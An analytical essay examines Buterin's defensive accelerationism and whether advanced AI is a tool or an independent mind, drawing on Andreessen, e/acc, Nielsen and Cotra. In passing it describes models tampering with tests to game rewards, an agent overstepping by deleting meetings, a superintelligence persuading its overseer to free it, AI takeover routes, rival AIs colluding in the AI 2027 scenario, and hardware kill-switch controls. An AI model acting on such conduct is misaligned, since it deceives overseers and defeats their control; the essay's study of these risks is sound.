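# Is Advanced AI a Tool or an Independent Agent? The AI Exception in Defensive Accelerationism

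## Defensive accelerationism and the place of AI in it

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the view that people should pursue technological progress in general but put the most effort into technologies that protect people and spread power. The name comes from *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions that no single company controls). The "d" stands for defence, but also for decentralisation, democracy and "differential", meaning that some technologies should move ahead of others.

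Buterin thinks the general case for optimism about technology has one large exception, advanced AI, because AI could become a mind that acts for itself and competes with people. Whether this "AI exception" holds depends on what sort of thing AI is, and people who agree with Buterin about most other technologies disagree with him about AI.

### What Buterin was answering

Buterin wrote the essay partly as a reply to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A month earlier, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) had argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that free markets are the best way to organise it, and that more technology can solve any material problem. AI is central to his argument. He calls it a "universal problem solver", expects it to prevent deaths from causes including car crashes and pandemics, and concludes that any slowing of AI will lead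 to deaths it would have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. He also lists "existential risk", the usual phrase for dangers that could wipe out humanity, among the names for what he describes as a six-decade campaign to demoralise society about technology. Andreessen writes that people will always be the masters of technology and that all machines work for us.

Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, noted that Buterin accepts much of this, including the complaint that fear and overzealous regulation have held back fields such as biotechnology. The two men disagree about AI and about whether progress needs steering at all.

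The first two names on the manifesto's closing list of "patron saints" are pseudonymous Twitter accounts, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Both were early voices of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. Jezos announced it in a May 2022 tweet, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out e/acc's tenets that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that thermodynamics favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, that life and intelligence are such arrangements, and that capitalism is a further form of intelligence, one that moves resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow. They infer that people should help this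 process along, and that regulators should not try to steer it, because any model of society simple enough for a regulator to use will be too simple to work.

The step from physics to policy is weak. Even if nature does tend in some direction, that alone gives nobody a reason to push the same way, and Jezos and bayeslord offer little further argument beyond an appeal to the "will of the universe". In their notes, they also declare no particular allegiance to biological life, expect intelligence to move onto non-biological hardware, and welcome the prospect. Buterin therefore had two quite different kinds of opponent on the accelerationist side. Andreessen is relaxed about AI because he thinks it will stay under human control, while Jezos and bayeslord are relaxed even if it does not. Evidence that AI can escape human control would count against Andreessen's view but mostly not against theirs,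 since they disagree with Buterin about what is worth preserving.

Other people wanted AI development to slow down or stop. Buterin sums up the AI safety movement's message to developers as "you should just stop", and he thinks it fails partly because it gives them nothing to build. He also describes proposals to put the most advanced AI in the hands of one body, such as a multinational consortium with the sole right to develop it. He shares much of the worry behind these proposals, but he thinks too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping that they use it well. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had provided an example that month when it tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, without explaining its reasons, and gave way after employees threatened to leave en masse.

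Buterin also ran online polls asking whether people would rather have a single organisation hold advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have it delayed by ten years for everyone. He varied the platform and the organisation. A majority preferred the delay in all nine versions, and in seven the margin was at least two to one. He concedes that each poll was small. The respondents were also self-selected, so the results are better evidence about his own audience than about the public.

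### What d/acc proposes

The default view in d/acc is that technology has mostly helped people and that delaying it is harmful. Buterin's main evidence in *My techno-optimism* is life expectancy, which rose so much over the past century, in both rich and poor countries, that the two world wars appear only as temporary dips. He concludes that even a decade of delay does enormous harm.

But Buterin does not think the improvement happens on its own. One generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but only because people set out to fix it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it through treaties such as the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after concern about the climate had drawn engineers and public money to the problem for decades. Buterin takes this as evidence against letting profit determine the direction of technology,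 which is his main disagreement with Andreessen outside AI.

Buterin prefers to steer technology towards defence. Some technologies make it easier to attack other people, and others make it easier to resist, where attacking means acting against people's interests in any way they have to respond to. He argues that the balance between the two affects how people are governed as well as how safe they are. His favourite example is Switzerland, where mountains helped a country with weak central government survive among stronger neighbours. He sees the reverse on the open Eurasian steppe, where invasion was easy. This is fairly intuitive, since people live under constant threat where defence is hard, and sooner or later someone strong offers protection and stays in charge.

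Technology can make defence easier, as mountains do. If buildings filter their air and vaccines arrive quickly, a government has less reason to impose restrictions during an epidemic. If software is secure, the police have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. Buterin sorts such technologies into physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and what he calls info-defence, which covers tools for spotting falsehood and fraud where people may disagree about who the attacker is. He credits the idea to effective altruists, who call it differential technology development. He admits that the sorting is imprecise. Nuclear weapons, for instance, favour attack, while nuclear power favours neither side.

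Defence alone is not enough for him, because a world government with total surveillance might also be very good at defence. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains the position by removing one part at a time:

- Without the preference for defence, what remains is a decentralised version of e/acc. It may prevent a global dictatorship by one group, but it has no good answer to catastrophe, or to AI disempowering people as a whole.
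- Without decentralisation, safety depends on a central authority, and the authority may itself be the source of the danger.
- Without acceleration, people give up the benefits of growth, and whoever quietly breaks the agreement to hold back gets ahead.

*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) describes the result as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension. That is a fair description of the part about defence and power, but AI fits into the synthesis less easily.

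### The exception for AI

Sorting technologies by whether they favour attack or defence does not require treating AI as special. A supporter of d/acc can oppose a new nuclear weapon because it favours attack, without thinking that the weapon is a new kind of thing. Buterin has other ordinary reservations about technology, which concern what people do with their inventions. He treats climate change as a major exception to a century of improvement, and he is uneasy about enthusiasm for military technology because enthusiasts seem to him to assume that the strongest power will reliably be on the right side.

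His claim about AI is separate from the rest of d/acc, and he more or less acknowledges this in *My techno-optimism*. He thinks d/acc applies well even if fears about AI turn out to be largely unfounded. He also concedes, after a long survey of defensive technologies, that none of it yet deals with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task. So a person could accept d/acc and reject the AI exception, or the other way round.

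Buterin thinks the pessimists were wrong on balance about earlier inventions, from the wheel to social media, which changed what people could do and which people held power. He makes an exception for AI, arguing that it may belong to a much smaller class because it is "a new type of mind" that could overtake ours. If he is right, its arrival is more like that of a new species than a new tool, and the good record of earlier technology is weak evidence about AI.

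Buterin is concerned about very capable AI systems that operate independently of people, not about all AI. He likes image-editing software in which an artist and a model improve a picture together, and he suggests that AI programs could make prediction markets (where people bet on future events) more useful. In 2023 he mainly advised building AI that extends human thinking rather than independent systems, and he named no specific means of slowing the dangerous kind. In 2025 he tried to fill that gap with proposals on legal liability and computing hardware.

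Some of his fears about AI would apply even if AI never became independent. He worries that automated surveillance would let a handful of people control a whole country, and that robot armies would replace soldiers who might refuse an order. These dangers are serious, but they come from people misusing a powerful tool. They justify caution about AI without showing that it differs in kind from earlier technology.

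### Models, agents and alignment

Most of the systems in this dispute are built around a language model, a program that produces text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, from the words before. After each guess, an automatic procedure compares the guess with the real text and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, possibly hundreds of billions of them, to improve later guesses. Predicting so much material well requires grammar, many facts and some ability to follow an argument. Developers do not program these abilities by hand, and they often cannot tell from the numbers alone what a model will do.

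Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the task is to repair software, the score may record only whether the software passes its tests afterwards. Because the score is a proxy for what the developers want, a model can score well without doing what they want, for example by learning to tamper with the tests.

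An AI agent is a model connected to software tools and run in a loop, so that it chooses and carries out many steps towards a task. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a dental check-up next week at a time that does not clash with work. The software around the model gives it this request and a list of available tools, such as a calendar and a web browser. The model outputs a command to open the calendar. The software carries out the command, adds the resulting list of free hours to the model's input, and runs the model again. The model then outputs a command to open the dentist's booking page, which shows a free slot on Tuesday afternoon. The model issues a command to reserve it, but another patient has just taken the slot and the page returns an error. The software adds the error to the input, and the model's next command reserves a slot on Thursday morning. The model then enters the appointment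 in the calendar and writes a short confirmation, and the loop ends.

The person in this example supplied the aim but none of the steps. With an ordinary chatbot, the same person would have opened the calendar and the booking page and decided what to do when Tuesday fell through, perhaps asking the model for advice. Both cases could use the same language model, but they differ in the software around it and in how often a person steps in.

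Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system is misaligned when it pursues something else. Misalignment differs from simple error, such as misreading a date and booking the wrong week. For example, a misaligned agent asked to book an appointment might delete a conflicting work meeting, completing the task competently but in a way its user would never have wanted. An agent can do this without having any wishes of its own.

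The AI exception requires a property that earlier technologies lacked, that advanced AI has or will have, and that weakens the usual reasons for optimism. An agent that wrongly clears somebody's calendar doesn't meet this standard, because people have long experience of machines that do the wrong thing. The candidates include acting without supervision, steering towards an outcome, having its own goals, running as many copies, working far faster than people, spreading to other computers and improving the next AI systems. Several of these already exist in simple forms, since a thermostat steers towards a temperature and a computer virus spreads without help. The case for the exception therefore depends on which property, if any, makes AI different in kind from earlier technology, and whether AI has or will have it.

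## The argument that AI is a new kind of mind

Buterin compares two sets of past events to argue that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. In *My techno-optimism*, he writes that people who call AI "just another technology" group it with social media, encryption, contraception, telephones, aeroplanes, guns, the printing press and the wheel. These inventions hurt people who had depended on the old order, and many people opposed them, but Buterin thinks the opponents were wrong on balance every time.

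His other set contains events in which one form of life or power surpassed another. He lists humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single-celled life, the origin of life itself and, with a "perhaps", the Industrial Revolution, when machines overtook people in physical strength. He puts AI in this set because he sees a serious chance that it will surpass human mental abilities and become the new "apex species". Andreessen gives that position to humans, and *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (Jones, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us".

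The events in Buterin's second list have less in common than his description suggests. When life began, there were no earlier living things for it to surpass. Multicellular organisms did not drive out single-celled ones, which are still far more numerous. The Industrial Revolution fits poorly, as Buterin concedes with his "perhaps", because its machines were ordinary technology that people continued to own and direct, although working horses mostly vanished from farms and roads once engines could do their job. Only the example of humans and monkeys closely resembles what he fears. Humans never set out to subdue monkeys, but many wild monkeys now survive only where people leave them some forest.

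### The argument in four premises

Buterin does not set out his argument in steps, but it can be reconstructed as four premises, about ability, ends, competition and the historical record:

1. AI may come to exceed human mental ability.
2. An AI that did so would be a mind with ends of its own, rather than an instrument for somebody else's.
3. When minds of very unequal ability compete, the weaker ones lose control.
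4. The record of ordinary technology contains no case of this kind.

If all four are true, the good record of ordinary technology gives little reason to expect AI to go well. This conclusion removes one reason for optimism without providing a reason for pessimism. Someone could accept it and still be optimistic about AI, perhaps because they trust developers to give it good ends. Buterin has separate reasons for caution, including estimates of the chance of extinction and the fear that a small elite could use AI to rule everyone else.

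The premise about ability is a forecast, and Buterin's argument requires only a real chance that it comes true. It is less clear how capable AI would have to be for the argument to hold. Superintelligence is usually defined by comparison with the best individuals, and the sceptical essay *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* makes the fair point that an AI could surpass them without being smarter than humanity collectively. Chess programs can beat any person, but people were collectively clever enough to conceive of these programs and get them working by trial and error. An AI that tried to take control would similarly face armies, courts and companies, which can do things that none of their members could do alone. This is only somewhat reassuring, since many AI systems might also work together.

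### The slave of an eight-year-old

Buterin uses science fiction to examine the premise about competition. He asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort for about 400 years alongside superintelligent machines called Minds. Buterin thinks the Minds run everything and the humans are little more than pets. He finds *Star Trek*, where a human crew gives orders to the ship's computer, more appealing, but he considers that arrangement very unstable. He imagines it as a stage perhaps a decade before computers fully control starships, which can then do without large hallways, artificial gravity and climate control.

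Part of his argument is that a person giving orders to a superintelligent machine would be less intelligent and less informed than the machine. If societies compete at all, he argues, those that leave decisions to machines will outperform those in which people insist on control. People would then give up control to keep up with rivals that had already done so, without any machine having to seize it.

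Buterin also thinks the machines might take control for themselves, and he supports this with a thought experiment. A person is legally the slave of an eight-year-old child but can talk to the child for a long time. Could the person persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free? Buterin admits that he has not run the experiment, but his instinctive answer is a strong yes.

Legal authority gives a person little protection against somebody who understands the situation far better. You would not need to use force or break any law. You would understand the paper better than the child does, and you could learn what the child enjoys and fears. If one approach failed, you could try another the next day, and you would need to succeed only once.

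However, the result depends partly on the child having nobody to ask for advice. When real eight-year-olds inherit money, the law protects them from this sort of persuasion by putting an adult in charge of it and by limiting what a child can sign away. People facing a superintelligence would have no guardian as capable as the AI, unless they used other AI systems, which they would then have to trust. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* recounts a similar analogy by Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, who deliberately leaves out the guardian. An eight-year-old with no trusted adult to turn to inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire a smart adult to run it and make the decisions a parent would make. The child's difficulty is telling good candidates from bad ones.

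Some of Cotra's candidates may be perfectly honest, but a slave wants to be free. Buterin puts a human being in the machine's place, which introduces a motive to escape, and whether a machine would have that motive is part of what he needs to show. If the child instead owned a library containing everything the adult knows, the child could keep that knowledge for life and nothing would try to escape.

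The argument about competing societies does not have this gap. A general might hand decisions to a wholly obedient program because the enemy's program reacts faster, and after a while nobody might understand the war well enough to take the decisions back. But this argument makes AI look less exceptional. In his notes on the essay, Nielsen observes that forces much larger than any individual already dominate people to a considerable extent, citing William Whyte's book *The Organization Man*. He adds that people who defend their work on advanced AI by saying China might otherwise get there first have already given up much of their agency to something larger than any human. Long before computers, rivalry between firms and between states pushed people into things they would not otherwise have chosen. AI could make that problem much worse, but the difference would be one of degree.

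### What chess engines show

Nielsen calls Buterin's passage about the eight-year-old plausible and grants that it has "some core truth", but he thinks it applies more narrowly than it seems to. He gives the example of chess, which is very competitive. Computers are vastly better at it than people, yet humans are still in control and the computers show no signs of taking over the world championship.

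This is a good counterexample to the unqualified premise, since it shows that superior ability and competition are not enough to make people lose control. But the world championship excludes engines because people want to know which person plays best, and Buterin is concerned with contests in which rivals are free to use machines. Correspondence chess is a better test, because players have days to consider each move and the ICCF, which governs the game, allows them to use engines.

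Correspondence chess has developed much as Buterin would predict. Leonardo Ljubicic, the 28th world correspondence champion, told an interviewer that no significant result was possible without engines and databases (The Washington Times, 2016). He thought success came from patiently feeding the computer more good ideas than one's opponent did. Players drew 87 per cent of the games in his final, and two drew all 16 of theirs.

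Seven years later the human contribution had shrunk further. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written just after he won the 32nd championship, Edwards (2023) recalls how he used to beat opponents who had engines. In one game the engines of the time favoured castling, which would have left him a pawn ahead in a drawn endgame. He moved a rook instead, having worked out that it led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Neural-network engines then made such wins very hard to find within about two years of their arrival, and strong events now regularly end without a single win. Edwards took the title with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error, whereas Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

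A player who chose every move unaided would do badly against these opponents. But players still have the kind of control that matters most to Buterin. Engines have taken over much of the choice of moves, but an engine searches for strong moves from the position on the board and does nothing to ensure that there is another tournament. People still decide what the game is for. Players choose whether to enter, and the ICCF writes the rules. At its 2023 congress, it considered a new tiebreaker to encourage more competitive play.

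People can also ban engines, or stop playing, without losing much. Edwards expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers to come under similar pressure within a decade, and their employers will find it harder to stop competing than a chess player would. An army would find it harder still, because it cannot ban its enemy's machines. Chess therefore supports Buterin's claim that competition shifts decisions to the more capable system, but it gives little reason to think that people cannot take those decisions back. They would be unable to do so only if the system had goals beyond its task or the stakes were too high for people to withdraw. Nielsen is right that the premise needs more work.

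### Which past cases are relevant

The premise about the record raises the problem of choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one. An insurer predicting how long a seventy-year-old marathon runner will live gets one estimate from data on seventy-year-olds and another from data on marathon runners, and the customer belongs to both groups. AI also belongs to several groups, including software, labour-saving machinery and possible weapons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, compare it with electricity. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares preparing for AI with preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials, on the grounds that, as far as anyone knows, nothing vastly more capable than humans has ever existed.

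The choice of historical comparison largely decides the conclusion, so people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree completely. Someone who starts from the printing press will expect AI to cause upheaval and then do a lot of good, while someone who starts from the rise of humans will expect it to displace people.

One argument for Buterin's view is that "technology" is too loose a category to support predictions. Treating it as a single thing is a "bucket error", in which someone lumps separate ideas together. For example, a girl who misspells a word may burst into tears because she thinks that being a writer and spelling correctly are the same thing. "Technology" similarly covers ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses, and the glucose monitors that keep people with diabetes alive. All of these apply knowledge and tend to increase what someone can do, but those shared traits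 don't show whether the next technology will do more good than harm.

The record also looks better than it is if people leave out the failures. Chemical weapons are technology, but they rarely appear in lists of inventions that people once foolishly opposed. Nielsen notes that people chose to give up or restrict asbestos, the pesticide DDT and CFCs (gases that damaged the ozone layer), and that they do this even when the industries involved are enormously profitable. Buterin's remark that the pessimists have "invariably" been wrong is easier to defend for his own list, which contains only things that people kept.

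Using the broad category is reasonable because nobody has observed a superintelligence, so no narrower class contains enough cases to support an estimate. Like "lying is wrong", the rule that new technology usually helps is then a sensible starting point that people can abandon when they have strong evidence about a particular case. This defence is awkward for Buterin, whose alternative class has four members, one of them doubtful, spread over billions of years. He also has no reason to put AI in that class unless he already thinks it will be a mind that can compete with people. His comparison with the rise of humans therefore illustrates his view vividly but isn't independent evidence for it.

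Someone can reason about AI without deciding whether it belongs with ordinary technologies or with the rise of humans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is 90 per cent confident that AI is an ordinary technology, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster if so. She gives a 10 per cent chance that it belongs with the rise of humans, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster in that case. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9 per cent, and 5 of those 5.9 points come from the possibility she thinks unlikely. She expects AI to turn out well, but she has good reason to treat it with unusual care. However, her estimate depends almost entirely on the 10 per cent figure, which cannot be derived from a history of inventions.

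The record is more useful if we ask why it has been good. Nielsen credits what he calls governance feedback loops, in which people notice that a technology is doing harm and respond, and the worse the threat, the stronger the response. This works only if people survive their early mistakes and have time to learn from them. As *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* points out, a badly built steam engine breaks and at worst kills its driver, whereas a comparable mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone. Time may also be short. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Cotra agreed that people have repeatedly used technology to solve problems that technology created. But she thinks AI will be a much harder case, because a superintelligence that nobody can control could arrive perhaps a year or less after AI automates AI research.

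This supports the premise better than the list of surpassing events does, because it identifies something that made earlier technology safer and that AI might lack. However, the feedback could fail even if AI were not a mind. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once somebody discovered how. A simple recipe for making a devastating plague in a kitchen would not be a new species, but people might get no second chance with it either.

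### The premise about ends

Buterin argues least for the premise that separates a mind from a tool, which is that an AI would have goals. He calls AI "a new type of mind" and writes of a superintelligence that "decides to turn against us" and of computers that "may wrest control", but he does not explain why a very capable system would do either. The closest he comes is an appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that for a very wide range of goals, a superintelligent entity would do better by acquiring resources and protecting itself, which could bring it into conflict with people. If that is right, an AI with a harmless-looking goal could still be dangerous. But the argument applies only to an AI that already has goals, so it gives no reason to think that a very capable AI would have any. Buterin also doubts that anyone knows how to give an AI a goal of protecting humans that will hold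 up in unexpected situations, but this worry about which goals an AI would have also depends on its having some.

A system can be very capable without having goals. A route planner can find the quickest way across a continent faster than any person, but it makes no difference to the program whether anybody drives there. Goals also do not require much ability, since even a tick will climb a stem of grass and wait for an animal to pass. People naturally associate minds with wanting things because every mind they know well belongs to an animal, and animals that did not seek food and safety left few descendants. AI systems come from a different process, training, though it might still produce systems that pursue goals. Calling AI a mind therefore does not settle whether it is an agent, which also depends on which of several meanings of "agency" is used.

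Buterin's own suggestions are hard to reconcile with the premise. Besides image-editing tools that keep the artist involved, he mentions the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI "mind" into separate components. One might interpret information about the world, another make plans and another carry them out, with feedback from a variety of people in between. Buterin thinks that human feedback at each step would reduce the incentive to leave high-level planning to the AI. If the proposal worked, the whole system might far exceed human ability without being a single mind with ends of its own. So he presumably does not believe that ability always brings independent ends.

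He does believe that someone will eventually build the dangerous kind, a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government can detect and stop every small group experimenting on its own hardware. No group of people using tools by hand, he writes, will be able to match it. This suggests a weaker premise, that at least some very capable AI will have ends of its own because some developers will choose to build it that way or fail to prevent it. The weaker version is much easier to defend, since one such system might be enough to cause a disaster. But the case for the exception would then depend on what developers do as well as on what intelligence is, and the rise of humans over monkeys is no evidence of how developers will behave.

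## How Buterin's case for the exception changed after 2023

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin comes closest to a plan for slowing dangerous AI when he wonders whether banning the most advanced research outright, and requiring developers to release their other models as open source, might be more popular than licensing a few companies. He doesn't propose this policy.

In 2024 Buterin discussed the essay with Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He asked whether AI was "the next big tool" or "the alternative to man". Wiblin suggested it could be both, and Buterin agreed, adding that so far AI had "absolutely been a tool". He expected this to change because AI keeps passing tests that people had proposed as marks of human uniqueness. In his view, these include the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

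The trend is decent evidence that AI will become more capable, but much weaker evidence that it will stop being a tool, because a machine can take over a task while people still decide whether to do it. Pocket calculators are better than people at long division, and people still see them as tools. Someone could accept everything Buterin says about the trend and still expect AI to remain a tool, though one that can do almost anything.

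He also lowered his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome, such as extinction, from about 10 per cent to 8 or 9, partly because progress in the year to March 2024 had felt slower than in the year before. He suspected that developers had already made a large, unrepeatable increase in training spending. But in January 2025, in *d/acc*, he pointed out that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 had shifted costs towards the computing a model does while it answers, so spending more on training was no longer the only way to improve models.

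Wiblin also suggested a cynical explanation for the essay's popularity, which was that Buterin hadn't chosen a side. He had agreed with optimists that technology is usually good and with pessimists that AI might not be, without saying which point should decide policy. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could probably achieve more by influencing what people build than by arguing over whether AI should go faster or slower. He described drawing pictures with an image model. One prompt is often enough to produce something dazzling, but getting a particular picture can take twenty rounds of erasing part of the image and asking the model to redraw it. Buterin wants more AI to work like this, with people gradually becoming more closely joined to their machines. He sees the alternative as an "alien organism" separate from humanity.

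### The objection about time

Defensive technologies and better tools take years to build. In 2024, Buterin accepted that his long list of them would matter a great deal if strong AI were 50 years away and very little if it were five. His own estimates ran from five to 500 years, so he thought it worth working on the whole range.

Buterin writes in *d/acc* that a sharper version of this objection was the most compelling he had received. Critics from the AI safety community argued that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. If so, they said, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and somebody would also have to slow the bad ones through regulation that might upset powerful people. Buterin concedes that his first essay did not address this and asks what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps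 five years away.

Buterin was wary of obvious forms of AI regulation such as SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state's governor vetoed it in 2024. Buterin thought the threshold was tied too closely to the technology of the moment, and he pointed to DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that came close to the best models but cost about $6 million to train. He also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

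The essay also gives Buterin's clearest account of what he wants instead of independent AI. He wants developers to build "AI-as-tools" today rather than "highly autonomous agents". Later, he expects virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces to tighten the feedback between people and AI, until superintelligence is a close combination of the two. He calls the tools "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots in Japanese comics and films that a pilot operates from inside, and contrasts them with "self-sustaining intelligent life".

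A mecha suit is far stronger than its pilot, but it is still a tool because it keeps responding to the pilot. Buterin extends this idea to systems in which AI makes nearly all the judgements. In deep funding, his scheme for dividing money among projects such as open-source software, human jurors compare a small random sample of projects and judge which contributed more to some outcome. Competing AI models estimate all the other contributions, and the scheme combines the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers. A system could therefore be very capable and do most of the work while still counting as a tool in Buterin's sense, because people set the standard.

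### Making users liable

One of Buterin's two answers to the objection about time is liability, which lets people who suffer legally recognised damage sue whoever is responsible. Liability could fall on users, developers or deployers (companies that offer AI as a service). Buterin thinks liability on users creates the best incentives, because users decide exactly how to use an AI, while the link between how a developer builds a model and what people later do with it is often unclear.

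The proposal relies on the difference between tools and agents. Suppose a property manager uses AI to chase late rent. If she has it draft letters and reads each one before sending it, an unlawful threat goes out only if she lets it. If she tells an agent to reduce the arrears and leaves it running for a month, she is liable for hundreds of messages she has never seen. Liability gives her a reason to prefer software that checks with her or comes with good evidence that it will behave, and gives developers a reason to sell it to her. The law also doesn't have to define autonomy, which is an advantage given how quickly the threshold in SB-1047 went out of date.

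Buterin concedes that some users would be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe. He replies that the average customer is worth suing, and he would accept some liability for deployers and developers, who have more money and much influence over a model's safety. But limited wealth is a problem even for fairly large customers. In an invented example, a firm worth $1 million can save $10,000 a year by leaving an agent unsupervised, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, so the firm ought to supervise the agent. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 a year. A rich developer is in the same position if the possible damage is human extinction, since no court would be left to award damages.

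Liability also requires somebody to sue, and a self-sustaining AI might not have a user. As a partial remedy, Buterin suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, perhaps by hacking it, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Owners would then have a strong reason to secure their computers and laboratories beforehand. This could reduce the damage an independent AI does, but it treats the AI as a hazard that property owners must prepare for. Liability therefore works best for ordinary accidents, where AI most resembles earlier technology, and worst for the independent AI that led Buterin to make his exception.

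### The soft pause

Buterin's other answer is a "soft pause", which he would support if convinced that liability was not enough. He wants people to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of preparing with wartime urgency could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

In the most detailed version of Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would put a trusted chip in new industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all provided digital signatures each week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one country's hardware while keeping another's running. Any of the three could start a pause by withholding its signature, and the machines would stop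 within about a week. Consumer laptops would not need the chip, and Buterin accepts that some computing power would remain during a pause.

The chip could not distinguish tools from agents, so it would stop both a program that reads hospital scans and an AI that was breaking into a power grid. But the difference affects why anyone would want such a switch. Buterin would use it if there were warning signs that near-superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophe, and he imagines a "runaway" system in a fast-moving battle with the people trying to stop it. If every AI stopped when its user told it to, people would not need to shut down most of the world's AI hardware to regain control, although governments might still want a way to stop users who were doing harm.

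Buterin acknowledges that both proposals are stopgaps, because a computation that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years. A pause helps only if people use the time well. He lists ways an AI might take over, such as hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust each other, and matches each with a defensive technology that d/acc already favours. The pause would also take years to prepare, since it would achieve little until most industrial hardware had the chip.

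### How far the exception had moved

The opening of *d/acc* repeats the 2023 worry that superintelligent AI may bring doom or leave people permanently without power, but adds the condition "if the technology is built in the wrong ways". In 2023 Buterin mainly contrasted AI with other technologies, whereas here he contrasts two ways of building AI, only one of which creates a rival. The exception now covers much less of AI, though Buterin has not quite changed his mind, because he already recommended tools in the earlier essay and still fears a new form of life in the later one.

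With this, Buterin concedes a good deal to people who call AI just another technology. The usual case for optimism about technology applies to present AI systems and perhaps to some extremely capable future ones. His remedy is also fairly ordinary, since he wants people to choose what to build and set the right incentives, as they did with solar panels. The comparison with humans surpassing monkeys is somewhat weaker too, because monkeys had no say in the design of humans.

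Buterin does not concede that developers will make the right choice. He apparently still believes that somebody might build an independent superintelligence, since his soft pause would make little sense otherwise. His 2025 position is best understood as the claim that AI is the first technology with a version that could compete with people for control, even if most versions never do. This is easier to defend than the claim that AI as such is a new species, but it requires a distinction between tools and agents that holds even when companies make money by selling autonomy.

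### Defending against a superintelligence

Buterin returned to the subject in July 2025 with *My response to AI 2027*. A group including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the writer Scott Alexander had published *AI 2027* that April. In its scenario, AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. In the worse of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems make a deal with each other, and in 2030 AI uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone.

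Buterin's main objection was that the leading AI in the scenario gains extraordinary powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argued that a civilisation with such advanced technology should also be able to clean its indoor air, detect new viruses quickly and make its computers much harder to hack. People could also have their own AI systems to warn them when another system was trying to manipulate them.

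Buterin was now more hopeful than in 2023, and thought that well-defended people with AI on their side might survive a hostile superintelligence. He still favoured slower progress, but his argument counts against plans to protect the world by giving one supposedly trustworthy country or company an unbeatable lead, because everyone else's defences would then fall behind.

However, his argument works only if the defending AI systems keep doing what their users want. If a city's water company protects its pumps with a model from the same developer as the attacking model, and both picked up the same unwanted goal in training, adding more defenders will not help. The deal between rival systems in *AI 2027* is a version of this problem. Buterin's argument therefore requires defenders to keep their AI a tool even when someone else has failed to do so.

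### Verdon's case against the exception

In March 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. a16z, the investment firm Andreessen co-founded, released the debate again in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Verdon runs Extropic, an AI hardware start-up, so his interest in the outcome is commercial as well as philosophical. They discussed open-source AI and concentrated power, whether anyone can steer acceleration, and autonomous agents as a possible form of artificial life.

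Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. But he thought it would be safer for AGI to arrive in eight years than in four, according to a PANews report on Coinlive. He argued that more computing power alone cannot speed up paths that really involve people and respect their circumstances. This fits his preference for tools, since a person who gives feedback at every step needs time to think.

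Verdon's view challenges the idea that a new kind of mind is a reason for caution. According to the e/acc tenets he helped write, AI is only the next stage of a process at least as old as life. This is slightly awkward for Buterin, because his own long-term hopes include people uploading their minds to computers. Both men can imagine a future in which most minds are not biological, but Buterin wants those minds to develop from existing people, and the tenets do not require that.

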